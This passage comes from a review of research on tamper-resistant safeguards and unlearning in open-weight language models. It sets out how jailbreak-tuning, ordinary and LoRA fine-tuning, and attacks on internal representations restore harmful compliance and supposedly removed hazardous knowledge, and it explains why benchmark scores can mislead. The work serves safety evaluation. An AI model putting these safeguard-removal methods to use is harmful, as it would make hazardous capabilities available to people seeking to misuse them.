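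- One left the weights alone and altered the model's internal representations while it ran.

For every attack except the last, the program tried 40 combinations of settings on each model, using earlier results to choose later combinations. This produced 320 fine-tuned copies of each model, or 6,720 in total. For each attack, the program discarded copies that had lost more than 10% of the original model's score on MMLU-Pro, the general knowledge test. It then kept the copy with the highest score on StrongREJECT, which measures harmfulness from 0 to 1.

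For each of the 21 models, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74. A model could get 0.74 by answering every harmful request with average grades just under 4 out of 5 for specificity and conviction, or by refusing about a quarter of the requests and answering the rest with top grades. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no added safeguard, each model's highest score was between 0.86 and 0.90.

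Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most effective attack. One form of it produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. But ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples was nearly as effective, averaging 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA. The French attack averaged 0.76. A tester who can't run every attack would therefore get only slightly lower scores, on average, by running just well-tuned ordinary fine-tuning. That may not hold for a safeguard designed specifically to resist ordinary fine-tuning.

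The added safeguards made little difference to the worst case. CRL, which groups the model's representations of harmful prompts together so that the model can't answer them in detail, lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.87. Two of TamperBench's authors had helped invent CRL, so hostility to the method is unlikely to explain this result. TAR lowered the worst score to 0.76. After the deliberate attacks, the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the ordinary model. This is a real improvement, although the TAR model had lost much of its general ability before anyone attacked it. TamperBench measured refusals here, so the result doesn't test TAR's main claim, which is about weapons knowledge.

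The results don't seem limited to small models. In shorter searches of 30 tries, LoRA attacks raised Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93. The 8-billion-parameter models in the same families had reached 0.81 and 0.83.

Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven published safeguards and applied each to three models with about 8 billion parameters. On two of the models, four of the safeguards left the average score after deliberate attacks within 0.04 of the score without a safeguard. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

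This second comparison favoured the attackers. The researchers tuned each fine-tuning attack to each model over 40 trials, but left the safeguards at the default settings from their original papers. Some of the rebuilt safeguards may also have been weaker than their inventors intended. In the researchers' checks, for example, one safeguard gave no measurable protection against harmless fine-tuning, though neither did the inventors' original code. The results are good evidence that developers can't rely on these methods as published, but weaker evidence about what each method could do after careful tuning.

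In a further experiment, the researchers ran 70 tries of a LoRA attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then let the search choose from additional optimisers, but the best attacks did not improve. Giving the attack more harmful examples raised the best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.70. This is only one attack on one model, but it suggests that a long list of optimisers and learning rates can make a test look more varied than it is. Twenty of the 28 attacks in the original TAR evaluation used the same dataset. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which the choice of training data strongly affected how well an attack worked, and say nobody yet has a general account of which attack settings a test needs and which are redundant.

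### Why the search needs a cap on lost ability

A tester who searches for the highest harmfulness score may find a model that scores well without being dangerous. The StrongREJECT grader scores answers on whether they are specific and convincing, but nobody follows the instructions to see if they work. A badly damaged model could therefore score well with detailed, confident answers that are wrong. Trying more settings makes the tester more likely to find such a model. The 10% cap removes the worst cases.

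The choice of 10% affects the results. When Hossain and colleagues allowed a loss of 20%, harmfulness scores rose further, most noticeably for two of the smaller Qwen models. A real attacker might accept a loss of 15% in exchange for a model that never refuses, and the researchers acknowledge that not every successful attack may need to preserve general ability. Their main scores are therefore probably somewhat lower than such an attacker could get.

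The cap is also relative to each model's score before the attack, so if a safeguard has already damaged the model, an attacked copy can pass the test and still be of little use. The released TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, so any attacked copy that scored above about 16% was within the cap. Random guessing on the benchmark's ten-option questions would score about 10%.

Chance also affects which copies pass. With 560 questions, the standard error for a model that scores 45% is about 2 percentage points, and a 10% relative loss for that model is 4.5 points. Using the same questions before and after the attack reduces the error, but some copies will still pass or fail when they shouldn't. Testers could deal with this by giving the winning copy a longer test.

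A model's ability also affects comparisons between models. After deliberate attacks, the smallest Qwen base model had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, and the 8-billion-parameter version had 0.84. Both refused about equally often, but the smaller one scored lower because it gave worse answers. A low score after an attack may therefore be due to a model's limited ability rather than its safeguards.

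### Tuned safeguards against weaker attacks

Several of the safeguards in TamperBench come from papers that assumed a weaker attacker. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran a separate test in which the attacker could train for at most 64 steps and only 2% of the training data was harmful. They first searched for the most effective attack within these limits on the model without a safeguard, and tuned the settings of two safeguards against it. They then searched again for both weak and strong attacks on the safeguarded models, so each side had a chance to adapt to the other.

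The tuned safeguards did help against the weaker attacks. One of them, Booster, trains a model so that a single step of harmful fine-tuning achieves as little as possible. It cut the harmfulness score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. The other safeguard, a simplified form of TAR in which the simulated attacker takes one step instead of 64, lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, neither safeguard, tuned or not, kept the score below 0.82 on any model.

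The weak attack is unrealistic for someone who has downloaded a model and wants to misuse it, because that person has no reason to stop after 64 steps or to dilute the harmful data. It is more realistic when a company lets customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers. The company can screen the training data, so a malicious customer may have to hide a few harmful examples among many harmless ones. An ordinary user's data could also contain some harmful material by accident. Booster's result on Qwen3-8B would be valuable in either case.

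### LoRA, accidents and attacks on internal states

A safeguard that resists full fine-tuning can still fail against LoRA, even though LoRA changes far fewer numbers. Qi and colleagues point to two attacks in the original TAR paper with the same settings, except that one changed all the weights and the other used LoRA. Full fine-tuning recovered only part of the suppressed accuracy in the published test, while LoRA largely broke the safeguard. Qi and colleagues also reproduced the LoRA result. In TamperBench, LoRA was almost as effective as full fine-tuning on average, and it takes less compute. A test of deliberate misuse therefore needs a separate search for good LoRA settings.

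Testing for accidental tampering requires a different kind of search. In TamperBench, fine-tuning on harmless text still made models more harmful, with very little loss of ability. But the program picked the most harmful result from 40 tries, which an ordinary user would have no reason to do, so these scores show how bad an accident could be rather than how bad one usually is. CRL looked better here than it did against deliberate attacks, a difference that a single overall score would hide. It lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26.

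Some attacks change a model's internal representations but not its weights. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, include these attacks in their definition of tampering, and Hossain and colleagues adopt this definition. Anyone running an open-weight model can make such changes because they control the program that runs it. Casper and colleagues cite the same paper as part of the evidence that a safeguard can resist some kinds of tampering and fail against others.

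In TamperBench, the attack on internal representations increased harmfulness only mildly in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each run took seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning attack, so Hossain and colleagues used one fixed group of settings that had worked well in earlier research. For every other attack, they ran 40 trials to find settings that suited the model. The models may resist this kind of attack, but the result may also understate the danger because the settings weren't adjusted for them.

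Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that known methods needing no fine-tuning raised attack success against safeguarded models to between 16% and 96%, from a starting rate that was below 10% in nearly every test. The inventors of RepNoise and TAR had claimed protection only against fine-tuning, so results of this kind don't contradict them. But the results show that a fine-tuning test can reveal little about how well a safeguard resists other kinds of attack.

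Casper and colleagues list several other methods that can weaken a model's safeguards, including storing the weights less precisely to save memory and training a second model to copy the first. They report that researchers have not yet tried these as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models. Some are also routine ways of making a model cheaper to run, so ordinary users could weaken a safeguard by accident.

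### What developers claim and what outsiders find

Casper and colleagues compared the claims in papers that propose safeguards with later tests by other people. The papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. As far as Casper and colleagues know, outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps at most.

The two figures are in different units. An attacker's program usually processes several examples in each step, so for one pass through the data

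steps = examples / batch size

Training on 10,000 examples takes 2,500 steps in batches of 4, but only about 313 in batches of 32. A claim about 10,000 examples could therefore be consistent with several hundred steps. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison but give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look clearer than it does in the original wording.

TAR's inventors first claimed that it resisted as many as 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues broke it within 1,000, and the revised paper claims consistent resistance for about 500, roughly a tenth of the original figure.

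The estimate of several hundred steps comes from people who built safeguards as well as from critics. Frank Rudzicz, who worked on RepNoise, and Dan Hendrycks, who worked on TAR, co-wrote the survey by Casper and colleagues with Peter Henderson, who worked on the paper that disputes both. The estimate could still be too low, because outside testers choose which safeguards to examine and may be more likely to publish when they break one. It covers only safeguards that developers add through later training. The same survey counts models with filtered pretraining data among those that resist thousands of steps, although the 10,000-step result from O'Brien and colleagues came from the builders' own test.

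Such a gap can appear even when the builders are honest. They usually develop a safeguard by attacking it, fixing what fails and attacking it again, so the final version is already tuned to the attacks they favour. An outsider starts with the finished model and looks for attacks the builders missed.

The difference between 500 and 5,000 steps may not matter much to an attacker, since Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The difference matters more to a developer or regulator deciding how far to trust a builder's figures. If outside tests have often found safeguards much weaker than their builders claimed, it is sensible to treat a new claim as provisional until someone else has tried to break the safeguard.

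### When a narrow threat model is fair

Every test has to limit the attacker. Casper and colleagues point out that trying every possible attack would take too much computation, since even ordinary fine-tuning can be done in so many ways. Thoroughly testing a narrow, stated threat model is useful, but it can also be evasive if the builder rules out exactly the attacks that would have worked.

One way to tell the difference is to ask what it would cost an attacker to ignore the limit.

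| Limit on the attacker | Cost of ignoring it | Where the limit is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot afford to train a comparable model from scratch | Very high | Deliberate misuse of open weights |
| Has little good training data on the hazardous subject | Possibly high | Safeguards that remove knowledge, if the data really is scarce |
| Stops after 500 steps | Low | Accidents and short fine-tuning jobs |
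| Uses only a few harmful examples among many harmless ones | Nothing, with open weights | Accidents, or a company's own fine-tuning service |
| Uses only moderate learning rates | Nothing, unless higher rates ruin the model | Ordinary use |
| Changes the model only by fine-tuning | Little or nothing | Accidents during fine-tuning |

The threat model in the revised TAR paper contains three of these limits. Tamirisa and colleagues consider only attackers who use fine-tuning, assume that the attacker won't use a significant fraction of the computation needed for the model's original training, and give 500 steps as an example of a reasonable budget. The second limit is fair, but 500 steps use only a minute fraction of that computation. An attacker could run many more steps and still stay within the second limit, so a test that stops at 500 covers only a small part of what the threat model allows.

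Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise only at moderate learning rates. Qi and colleagues note that the threat model didn't list this limit, though Rosati and colleagues did disclose that higher rates can break the safeguard. High rates can ruin a model, but if one removes the safeguard and leaves the model useful, the attacker has succeeded. Testers can therefore include high rates and discard any model that has lost too much ability, as TamperBench does.

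It also matters when the builder sets the limit. A limit set before the tests can be wrong, but the builder didn't choose it to fit the results. If the builder narrows a claim after a failure, the old tests are weak evidence for the narrower claim, because the builder chose it after seeing where the safeguard fails. Tamirisa and colleagues handled this properly by running a new set of attacks to support their narrower claim for TAR.

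Their summary still leaves out part of the limit. It states that attackers cannot remove the safeguards "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning", but the paper reports that TAR's resistance to LoRA-type methods, which are also fine-tuning, is uneven. The summary would mislead a reader who wants to know whether TAR would stop someone with a rented graphics processor and a free LoRA program. A more accurate version would name the kinds of fine-tuning that TAR resisted and mention that it does less well against LoRA.

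## What a low score says about what the model still knows

After an attack on an unlearning safeguard, a model can score low on a test of hazardous knowledge and still have that knowledge, though testers usually take a low score to mean that it doesn't. The test may fail to detect the knowledge, or the safeguard may suppress knowledge that harmless training would bring back. Qi and colleagues found signs of both problems in TAR.

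### Reading an answer from four letters

The program that scores WMDP checks which of the letters A to D is most likely to come next and records that letter as the model's answer. Suppose the model gives the word "The" a probability of 90%, the letter A 0.4%, and each of the other three letters less. The program records A, even if the model would have written a sentence ending with the correct answer, C.

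This method takes little compute, is repeatable, and works on models that can't hold a conversation. But it measures only a preference among four letters at one position. Qi and colleagues point out that a model might lose the ability to pick the right letter and still give the answer in a free-form reply.

According to *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, unlearning methods that change the weights rely on the assumption that a model's answers to held-out questions are enough to show what it still knows. Experiments in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) give reason to doubt this. The researchers applied four unlearning methods to two open-weight models and tested the models with several question formats. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one method cut the probability of the correct answer by 58.12% in one format and by only 5.67% in another. The researchers suspect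 that such methods teach a model to refuse a certain style of question rather than to identify a piece of knowledge and withhold it.

### The first TAR model under other prompts

Qi and colleagues tested the first TAR biosecurity model with different prompts and no fine-tuning. They varied whether the prompt included the chat template (the markers that Llama-3 models use around a user's words) and whether it included the special token that marks the start of a text. The standard WMDP test uses neither. The table gives the accuracy on the biosecurity questions when the program reads only the four answer letters.

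| Prompt | Ordinary model | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard format | 71.1% | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| With start token | 73.2% | 39.8% | 24.3% |
| With chat template | 56.5% | 30.0% | 25.1% |
| With both | 50.2% | 35.4% | 25.1% |

Adding one token raised the first TAR model's score from 24.0% to 39.8%. With 1,273 questions, the standard error of each score is under 1.5 percentage points, so the difference is too large to be due to chance.

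The ordinary model's results also show a weakness in scoring models by their answer letters. The chat template lowered its score by 15 to 23 points, though it is very unlikely that the template removed any of its knowledge of biology. The template probably led the model to reply in sentences, so its first token was often not a letter. Qi and colleagues saw this in the first TAR model, whose replies in chat format were mostly free text.

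They therefore had both people and GPT-4o read the full replies and work out which option the model had chosen, counting replies with no clear choice as wrong. By either method, the first TAR model scored above 45%, compared with 35.4% when the program read only the letters. Because of its training in biology, GPT-4o might have read a correct answer into a vague reply, but this is unlikely to explain the increase, since the score also rose when people read the replies.

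Without any attack, the model could score higher than its published average of 31.3% after 28 attacks, if someone asked the questions in chat format and read the whole reply. This undermines the idea that a score of 24% meant the knowledge was gone. It doesn't contradict TAR's main claim, which excludes attacks that rely only on prompts.

Tamirisa and colleagues traced the problem to their retain set, which included a general collection of instructions and replies. This collection contained a significant amount of the biology content they wanted the model to lose, so the training was suppressing the material with one dataset and preserving it with another. The chat format may have helped bring the knowledge out because the contaminated data was also written as instructions and replies.

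They cleaned the data and trained a second model with the same method and settings. Its score stayed between 24.3% and 28.1% in all four formats, and reading its full replies no longer raised the score. The standard test alone would not have revealed the improvement, because the contaminated model scored slightly lower than the clean one in that format.

The second model's low scores are still hard to interpret because it also answers many harmless biology questions with nonsense. It remained sensitive to the prompt on other tasks. The start token reduced its score on coding problems from 21.1% to zero, while the ordinary model's score barely changed. Stable WMDP scores in four formats are good evidence that the original fault is gone, but they don't rule out a higher score in a fifth format.

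### Questions that models can answer without the knowledge

WMDP can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option answers 46% of the biology questions correctly. They also gave three language models the options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. The highest-scoring model had a reported knowledge cutoff before WMDP was published, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

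All three models got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right in this way. By guessing at random, all three would have been right on only about 20. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions and used the other 868 as a more robust test. Before any attack, their models scored as follows.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | Other 868 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
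| Strictest filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Two-stage filter in the last part of training | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The filtered models' scores on the full test suggest a fair amount of knowledge about the subject, but their scores on the 868 questions are closer to the 25% expected from guessing. Some guessable questions probably remain among these, because O'Brien and colleagues removed a question only if all three models got it right.

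The correction makes less difference to the comparison between models. The strictest filter removed 46% of the unfiltered model's margin above guessing on the full test and 47% on the 868 questions. It also lowered accuracy on the guessable questions by 24 points, so these questions must measure some knowledge too. Testers could therefore compare two models with either version of the test and reach much the same conclusion, but they need the corrected version to judge how close a model is to knowing nothing.

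O'Brien and colleagues also used a version of the test in which the options never appear together. The program puts each answer after the question, calculates the probability the model assigns to it, adjusts for the answer's length and selects the most probable one. They dropped 197 questions that make sense only with the options side by side, such as those that include "all of the above". On the remaining 1,076, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing.

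One attack, which altered the filtered models' internal states, raised their scores on the multiple-choice version of the test but not on the version without visible options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. A tester who used only multiple choice, the usual format, could have concluded that the attack had recovered hazardous knowledge.

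A filtered model might also score low because the filter removed some of the multiple-choice questions in its training data, leaving it less familiar with the format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that their word list flagged. Both models gained about two points on the 868 questions, so the gap between them remained. The filtered model therefore probably scored low because it lacked knowledge of the subject.

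The first TAR model's score of just over 45% with full replies is about what a model could get through the shortcut of choosing the longest option, so the score alone doesn't prove that it knew the biology. Retained knowledge is still the more likely explanation, because the training data contained the material and the effect disappeared when Tamirisa and colleagues removed it. Running the same comparison on the 868 questions would give stronger evidence.

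### When a grader's mistakes change the verdict

Tests of refusal avoid the problem with letters because a grader reads the model's whole answer, but graders make mistakes. Suppose a grader recognises a share s of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. The harmfulness rate it reports is then

reported rate = f + (s − f) × true rate

If s is 90% and f is 5%, a true rate of 80% is measured as 73%, and a true rate of 30% is measured as 30.5%. The difference shrinks from 50 points to 42.5. A grader that is better than chance and makes the same kinds of mistakes on both models can shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it.

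The verdict can change when the grader treats the two models differently, which is a particular risk with safeguards that make a model write nonsense. A program that searches for refusal phrases will count a garbled answer as compliance because it contains none of those phrases. A grader that looks for useful help may correctly count the same answer as harmless, but may also miss a harmful answer that is only partly garbled.

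After attack, TAR's refusal version complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. A small difference in the grader's error rate between the two models could account for this gap. If both models actually complied with 72.5% of requests, and the grader judged the ordinary model perfectly but missed 12% of the TAR model's harmful answers, the TAR model's measured rate would be about 63.9%. There is no evidence that this happened, but people would need to check a sample of answers from both models to rule it out.

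Grading errors are a much less plausible explanation for RepNoise's failure. The same classifier graded the original tests, where the safeguard held, and the reruns with shuffled data, where it failed. The classifier would have had to make very large errors in only one of the two sets of tests to produce this change.

Qi and colleagues didn't measure their graders' error rates, but they used more than one test of harmfulness, which is useful because the tests can disagree. For the second TAR model, adding the start token lowered the share of harmful answers on SORRY-Bench from 39.2% to 32.2%, but raised it on HEx-PHI from 18.8% to 21.8%. Whether the token seems to make the model safer therefore depends on which benchmark a tester uses.

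### Recovery from harmless training data

A tester can try every reasonable prompt and still miss knowledge that the safeguard has suppressed. Qi and colleagues therefore propose a test based on further training. If a model has lost some knowledge, further training on data without that knowledge should not restore it. If the knowledge does come back, it must still have been in the weights.

Qi and colleagues applied this test to RepNoise, whose developers had said that it works by removing information about harmful representations. They fine-tuned the released model on two sets of 100 harmless examples. One set taught the model to adopt an obedient persona. The other contained ordinary requests and answers that earlier researchers had selected while studying how harmless data can weaken safeguards.

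Both sets largely restored the model's ability to answer harmful questions, as measured on three benchmarks over five runs. The training used about as much computation as the original attacks. The persona examples probably made the model more willing to obey, but that alone doesn't supply the content of an answer. A hundred harmless examples could not have taught the model how to help with the many kinds of harm in those benchmarks, so most of what it needed must have survived the safeguard.

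To test TAR, Qi and colleagues took the second model, which Tamirisa and colleagues had trained on the cleaned data, and fine-tuned it for 1,000 steps on biology text from TAR's retain set. Accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions largely recovered with both the original training program and the standard one. Qi and colleagues conclude that TAR had not removed the information and that researchers should be careful about calling such methods "unlearning".

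### Could the harmless text have taught the answers?

This conclusion depends on whether the training data lacked the knowledge. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises this as a general problem with tests that retrain a model. Information that appears after an attack may have survived unlearning, or the attack may have put it there.

For TAR, the second possibility deserves serious consideration because the retain set was closely related to the test. Tamirisa and colleagues started with text selected for its relevance to biology. A language model sorted the passages by whether they concerned cellular biology, putting 7,558 in the forget set and 42,426 in the retain set. The retain set was therefore mostly biology text too, and the language model may have sorted some passages wrongly. Qi and colleagues describe the retain set as irrelevant to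 weapons knowledge, but that is less certain than they suggest.

Related text can also raise a score without teaching any correct answers. O'Brien and colleagues' deliberately false papers about biological threats seem to have done this, and ordinary biology text might have had a similar effect on the TAR model.

Still, neither effect is likely to explain most of the recovery. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on text directly about biological threats, so it would be surprising if a tenth as many steps on more general biology taught the TAR model most of the answers. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the TAR model was built on a more capable model and might have learned faster.

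Qi and colleagues also found that, with some settings and seeds, training on the retain set restored the TAR model's accuracy on the WMDP chemistry and cybersecurity questions. The biology text in the retain set can't teach a model much about computer security, so the model must already have had that knowledge. This result also suggests that the safeguard had suppressed a more general ability to answer technical questions, and that accuracy on biosecurity recovered partly because that ability returned.

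Tamirisa and colleagues' experiment with economics text seems to be evidence against the idea that harmless data restores suppressed knowledge, because the biosecurity model's accuracy on hazardous questions rose by only two points.

The experiments differed in at least two relevant ways. Tamirisa and colleagues trained on economics text, which is further from biology than the retain set Qi and colleagues used, and their learning rate was one tenth as high. The lower rate was enough to improve the model's economics score, but it may have been too low to disturb the safeguard. Training on economics text at the higher rate would help separate the two explanations. If accuracy on the hazardous questions recovered, the knowledge could not have come from the economics text. If it didn't recover, the biology content of the retain set would look more important, but the knowledge could still be present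 and need related text to bring it out.

The economics result therefore shows that the safeguard survives one mild kind of harmless training, not that TAR removed the knowledge. We can learn something useful about ordinary users from it, but little about an attacker.

### Telling removed knowledge from hidden knowledge

The clearest way to tell whether training revealed knowledge or taught it is to give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a similar test as the gold standard for unlearning in smaller models: researchers compare the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. Retraining a modern language model this way is usually too expensive, so researchers rely on indirect measures, for which they have no common standard.

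The filtered and unfiltered models from O'Brien and colleagues come close to this comparison for biological threats. They have the same architecture and were trained on the same amount of text. Further training on the same encyclopedia articles brought the hazardous knowledge back in the unfiltered model with Circuit Breaking but not in the filtered model, so the articles can't have been the source of that knowledge. All the project's pretraining was done under a $476,000 computing contract, which is far more than most academic groups could spend on a test.

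Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a cheaper test. They define removal in terms of what the weights reveal about a fact. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has fully removed the answer, the final weights should be no different, apart from chance, from those of a model that had originally learned the other date. In mathematical terms,

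I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the weights before unlearning, U(θ) is the weights afterwards, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can directly calculate what a large model still knows after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining. They choose a set of facts, such as the years of different events, where learning one shouldn't help the model guess another. After applying unlearning to all of them, they retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the remaining fifth. If accuracy on that fifth rises sharply, the model must still have contained those facts.

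WMDP was not suitable for this in its original form, because some questions rely on the same information and others test skills. Deeb and Roger made a version with less overlap. They also used events of the 20th century, general knowledge questions and invented birthdays. They measured success as

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining / original model's accuracy after the same retraining

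Both accuracies are for the untouched facts. For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method they tested, when unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. These methods included RMU, which Li and colleagues published with WMDP.

The formula somewhat overstates recovery because it doesn't subtract guessing. If the original model scored 70% and the unlearned one scored 62%, the recovery rate would be 89%. Subtracting the guessing level of 25% from both scores would give (62 − 25) / (70 − 25), or 82%, which is still most of the knowledge.

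Two checks make the result more convincing. First, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen the invented birthdays. Its best score on the birthdays left out of the retraining was 31.2%, not far above guessing, so the retraining taught it very little about them. Second, they hid birthdays in a model that had learned them. Its accuracy on those birthdays rose from 35% to 83% after retraining, so the test could detect hidden knowledge.

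In one experiment, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep fell to 25%. Retraining still brought back much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. A model can therefore score very low, even on all the material tested, and still hold the information it was meant to forget.

Two of the methods did much better on birthdays that the model had learned through fine-tuning just before the test, with recovery rates under 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, making such facts easier to erase. They tried only one such dataset, but the result suggests that unlearning methods may look better on newly taught facts, which many researchers use for testing, than on knowledge from pretraining.

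Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, reached a similar conclusion about RMU with far less training. They recovered most of the hazardous capabilities by fine-tuning on 10 unrelated examples, and also by removing certain directions from the model's internal activations, which involves no new text. Ten unrelated examples could hardly teach a model the answers to more than a thousand biology questions, so this is stronger evidence of hidden knowledge than the experiment with TAR's retain set. Boyi Wei, Yangsibo Huang and Peter Henderson worked on both this paper and the one by Qi and colleagues, but Deeb and Roger were a separate team.

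Neither paper reports a retraining test of TAR. Deeb and Roger did test the released RepNoise model, after dividing its training data into groups with little overlap. By searching a wide range of settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. This supports the finding that RepNoise leaves the information in place.

The retraining test can show that knowledge remains, but it can't prove that it's gone. Deeb and Roger note that the test might fail if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, because retraining on some facts would then not restore the others. The test also doesn't work well for skills such as coding, because training on one task improves performance on others even if the model never had the skill.

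Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require removing knowledge if it is hard enough to reach. TAR makes a narrower claim of this kind, about how long an attacker needs to train. Hidden knowledge is compatible with that claim, but it may let an attacker train on general biology text instead of specialist data on the hazardous subject. A biologist fine-tuning the model for ordinary work might also restore the knowledge by accident.

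## What a safeguard does to the rest of the model

Most people who download an open-weight model never try to remove its safeguards, but they still get any side effects. A model uses the same weights to do arithmetic, hold a conversation and answer questions about biology, so training that suppresses one ability can damage others. Qi and colleagues found that TAR did a lot of this damage, most of which didn't show up on the usual test of general ability.

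### What should stay the same

In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, most of whom also developed RepNoise, set out criteria for safeguards against harmful fine-tuning. Two concern side effects. A safeguarded model should keep its existing abilities (stability) and remain easy to train for harmless purposes (trainability).

Stability means that

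g(M*, D_ref) ≈ g(M, D_ref)

where M is the ordinary model, M* is the safeguarded one, D_ref is a set of harmless tasks and g measures performance on them. Rosati and colleagues recommend standard tests such as MMLU for this. They add that a safeguard shouldn't make the model less safe in other ways, for example by making it more biased or easier to manipulate with prompts.

Trainability compares how quickly the two models learn something harmless:

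g(M*(t₁), D_ok) ≈ g(M(t₂), D_ok), with |t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε

Here D_ok is the harmless data, t₁ and t₂ are the numbers of training steps, and ε is the largest difference in steps that the developer will accept. The tester should choose a task that the model does badly before training and much better afterwards, because otherwise there is too little learning to compare.

Rosati and colleagues treat trainability as optional, because a model that nobody can retrain is still protected from attackers. But they expect that people would try to undo the safeguard on such a model just to do harmless work, and any method those people published would help attackers too. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) makes trainability part of its definition of immunization. The safeguard must make harmful fine-tuning difficult without making other fine-tuning difficult, and the model must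 still do its original task well.

A tester also needs to test the model on harmless questions close to the hazardous subject, where damage is most likely. A general test may not cover them. For example, when Tamirisa and colleagues measured general knowledge with MMLU, they left out the subjects related to the field they were restricting.

### TAR's effect on general ability

Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR lowered accuracy on the remaining MMLU subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The loss was 12.6 points for the biosecurity version, 11.7 for chemistry and 7.5 for cybersecurity.

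Qi and colleagues then ran a wider range of tests on the two released biosecurity models. They compared the models with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the ordinary model from which Tamirisa and colleagues had made both.

| Test | Ordinary model | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 20.4% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
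| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| TruthfulQA (truthful, informative answers) | 44.2% | 27.6% | 31.6% |
| MT-Bench (conversation, from 1 to 10) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

The MMLU scores fell by about as much as Tamirisa and colleagues had reported, but both TAR models almost completely lost the ability to solve school mathematics problems. Many of their answers were nonsense. For example, when given a problem about a woman who sells duck eggs, the second model started a sensible sentence and then produced fragments of code and unrelated words.

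The table probably overstates how well the TAR models perform, because Qi and colleagues ran each test with and without the start token and reported the better score. The second TAR model scored 24.9% on BBH without the token and 0.2% with it. On MT-Bench, it scored 5.3 with the token and 2.3 without it. A user who kept to one format could not get both scores in the table. The ordinary model's scores changed much less between formats.

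### Why MMLU missed the collapse

The MMLU program checks only which of four letters the model ranks highest, so the model has to get just one token right and doesn't have to write anything. A mathematics or coding problem may need a hundred or more tokens in a row, and one bad token can make the rest of the answer wrong.

Suppose a damaged model has a 3% chance of going off track at each token and never recovers. It would stay on track through a 100-token answer only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). At 0.1% per token, it would do so about 90% of the time. A fault that affects 3% of tokens would ruin nearly every long answer but could have little effect on a test that scores only one token position.

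The second TAR model scored 55.0% on MMLU, compared with 65.7% for the ordinary model. Since guessing would score 25%, it kept 74% of the ordinary model's margin above guessing. On GSM8K, it kept 6% of the ordinary model's score. A developer who saw only the MMLU result might consider the loss in capability acceptable.

The model's conversation held up better than its mathematics, perhaps because the data that Tamirisa and colleagues used to preserve ordinary behaviour included many instructions and replies. Someone who chatted with the model for a few minutes might have thought it only somewhat worse than the original. But the chat format doesn't fully explain the difference, since Qi and colleagues also used that format when they tested the model on MATH, where its score fell by about four fifths.

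### Separating lost ability from the wrong format

A low score on a written test can also mean that the model gave the right answer in a form the scoring program didn't recognise. The program for GSM8K, for example, looks for the final answer after a particular marker.

Hossain and colleagues checked for this when they tested the released TAR model in TamperBench. They used MMLU-Pro and read the chosen letter from the model's written answer. The TAR model scored about 18%, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. In 22% of its answers, the TAR model gave no letter despite the prompt's instruction to give one, and often wrote out one of the options instead. The ordinary model always gave a letter.

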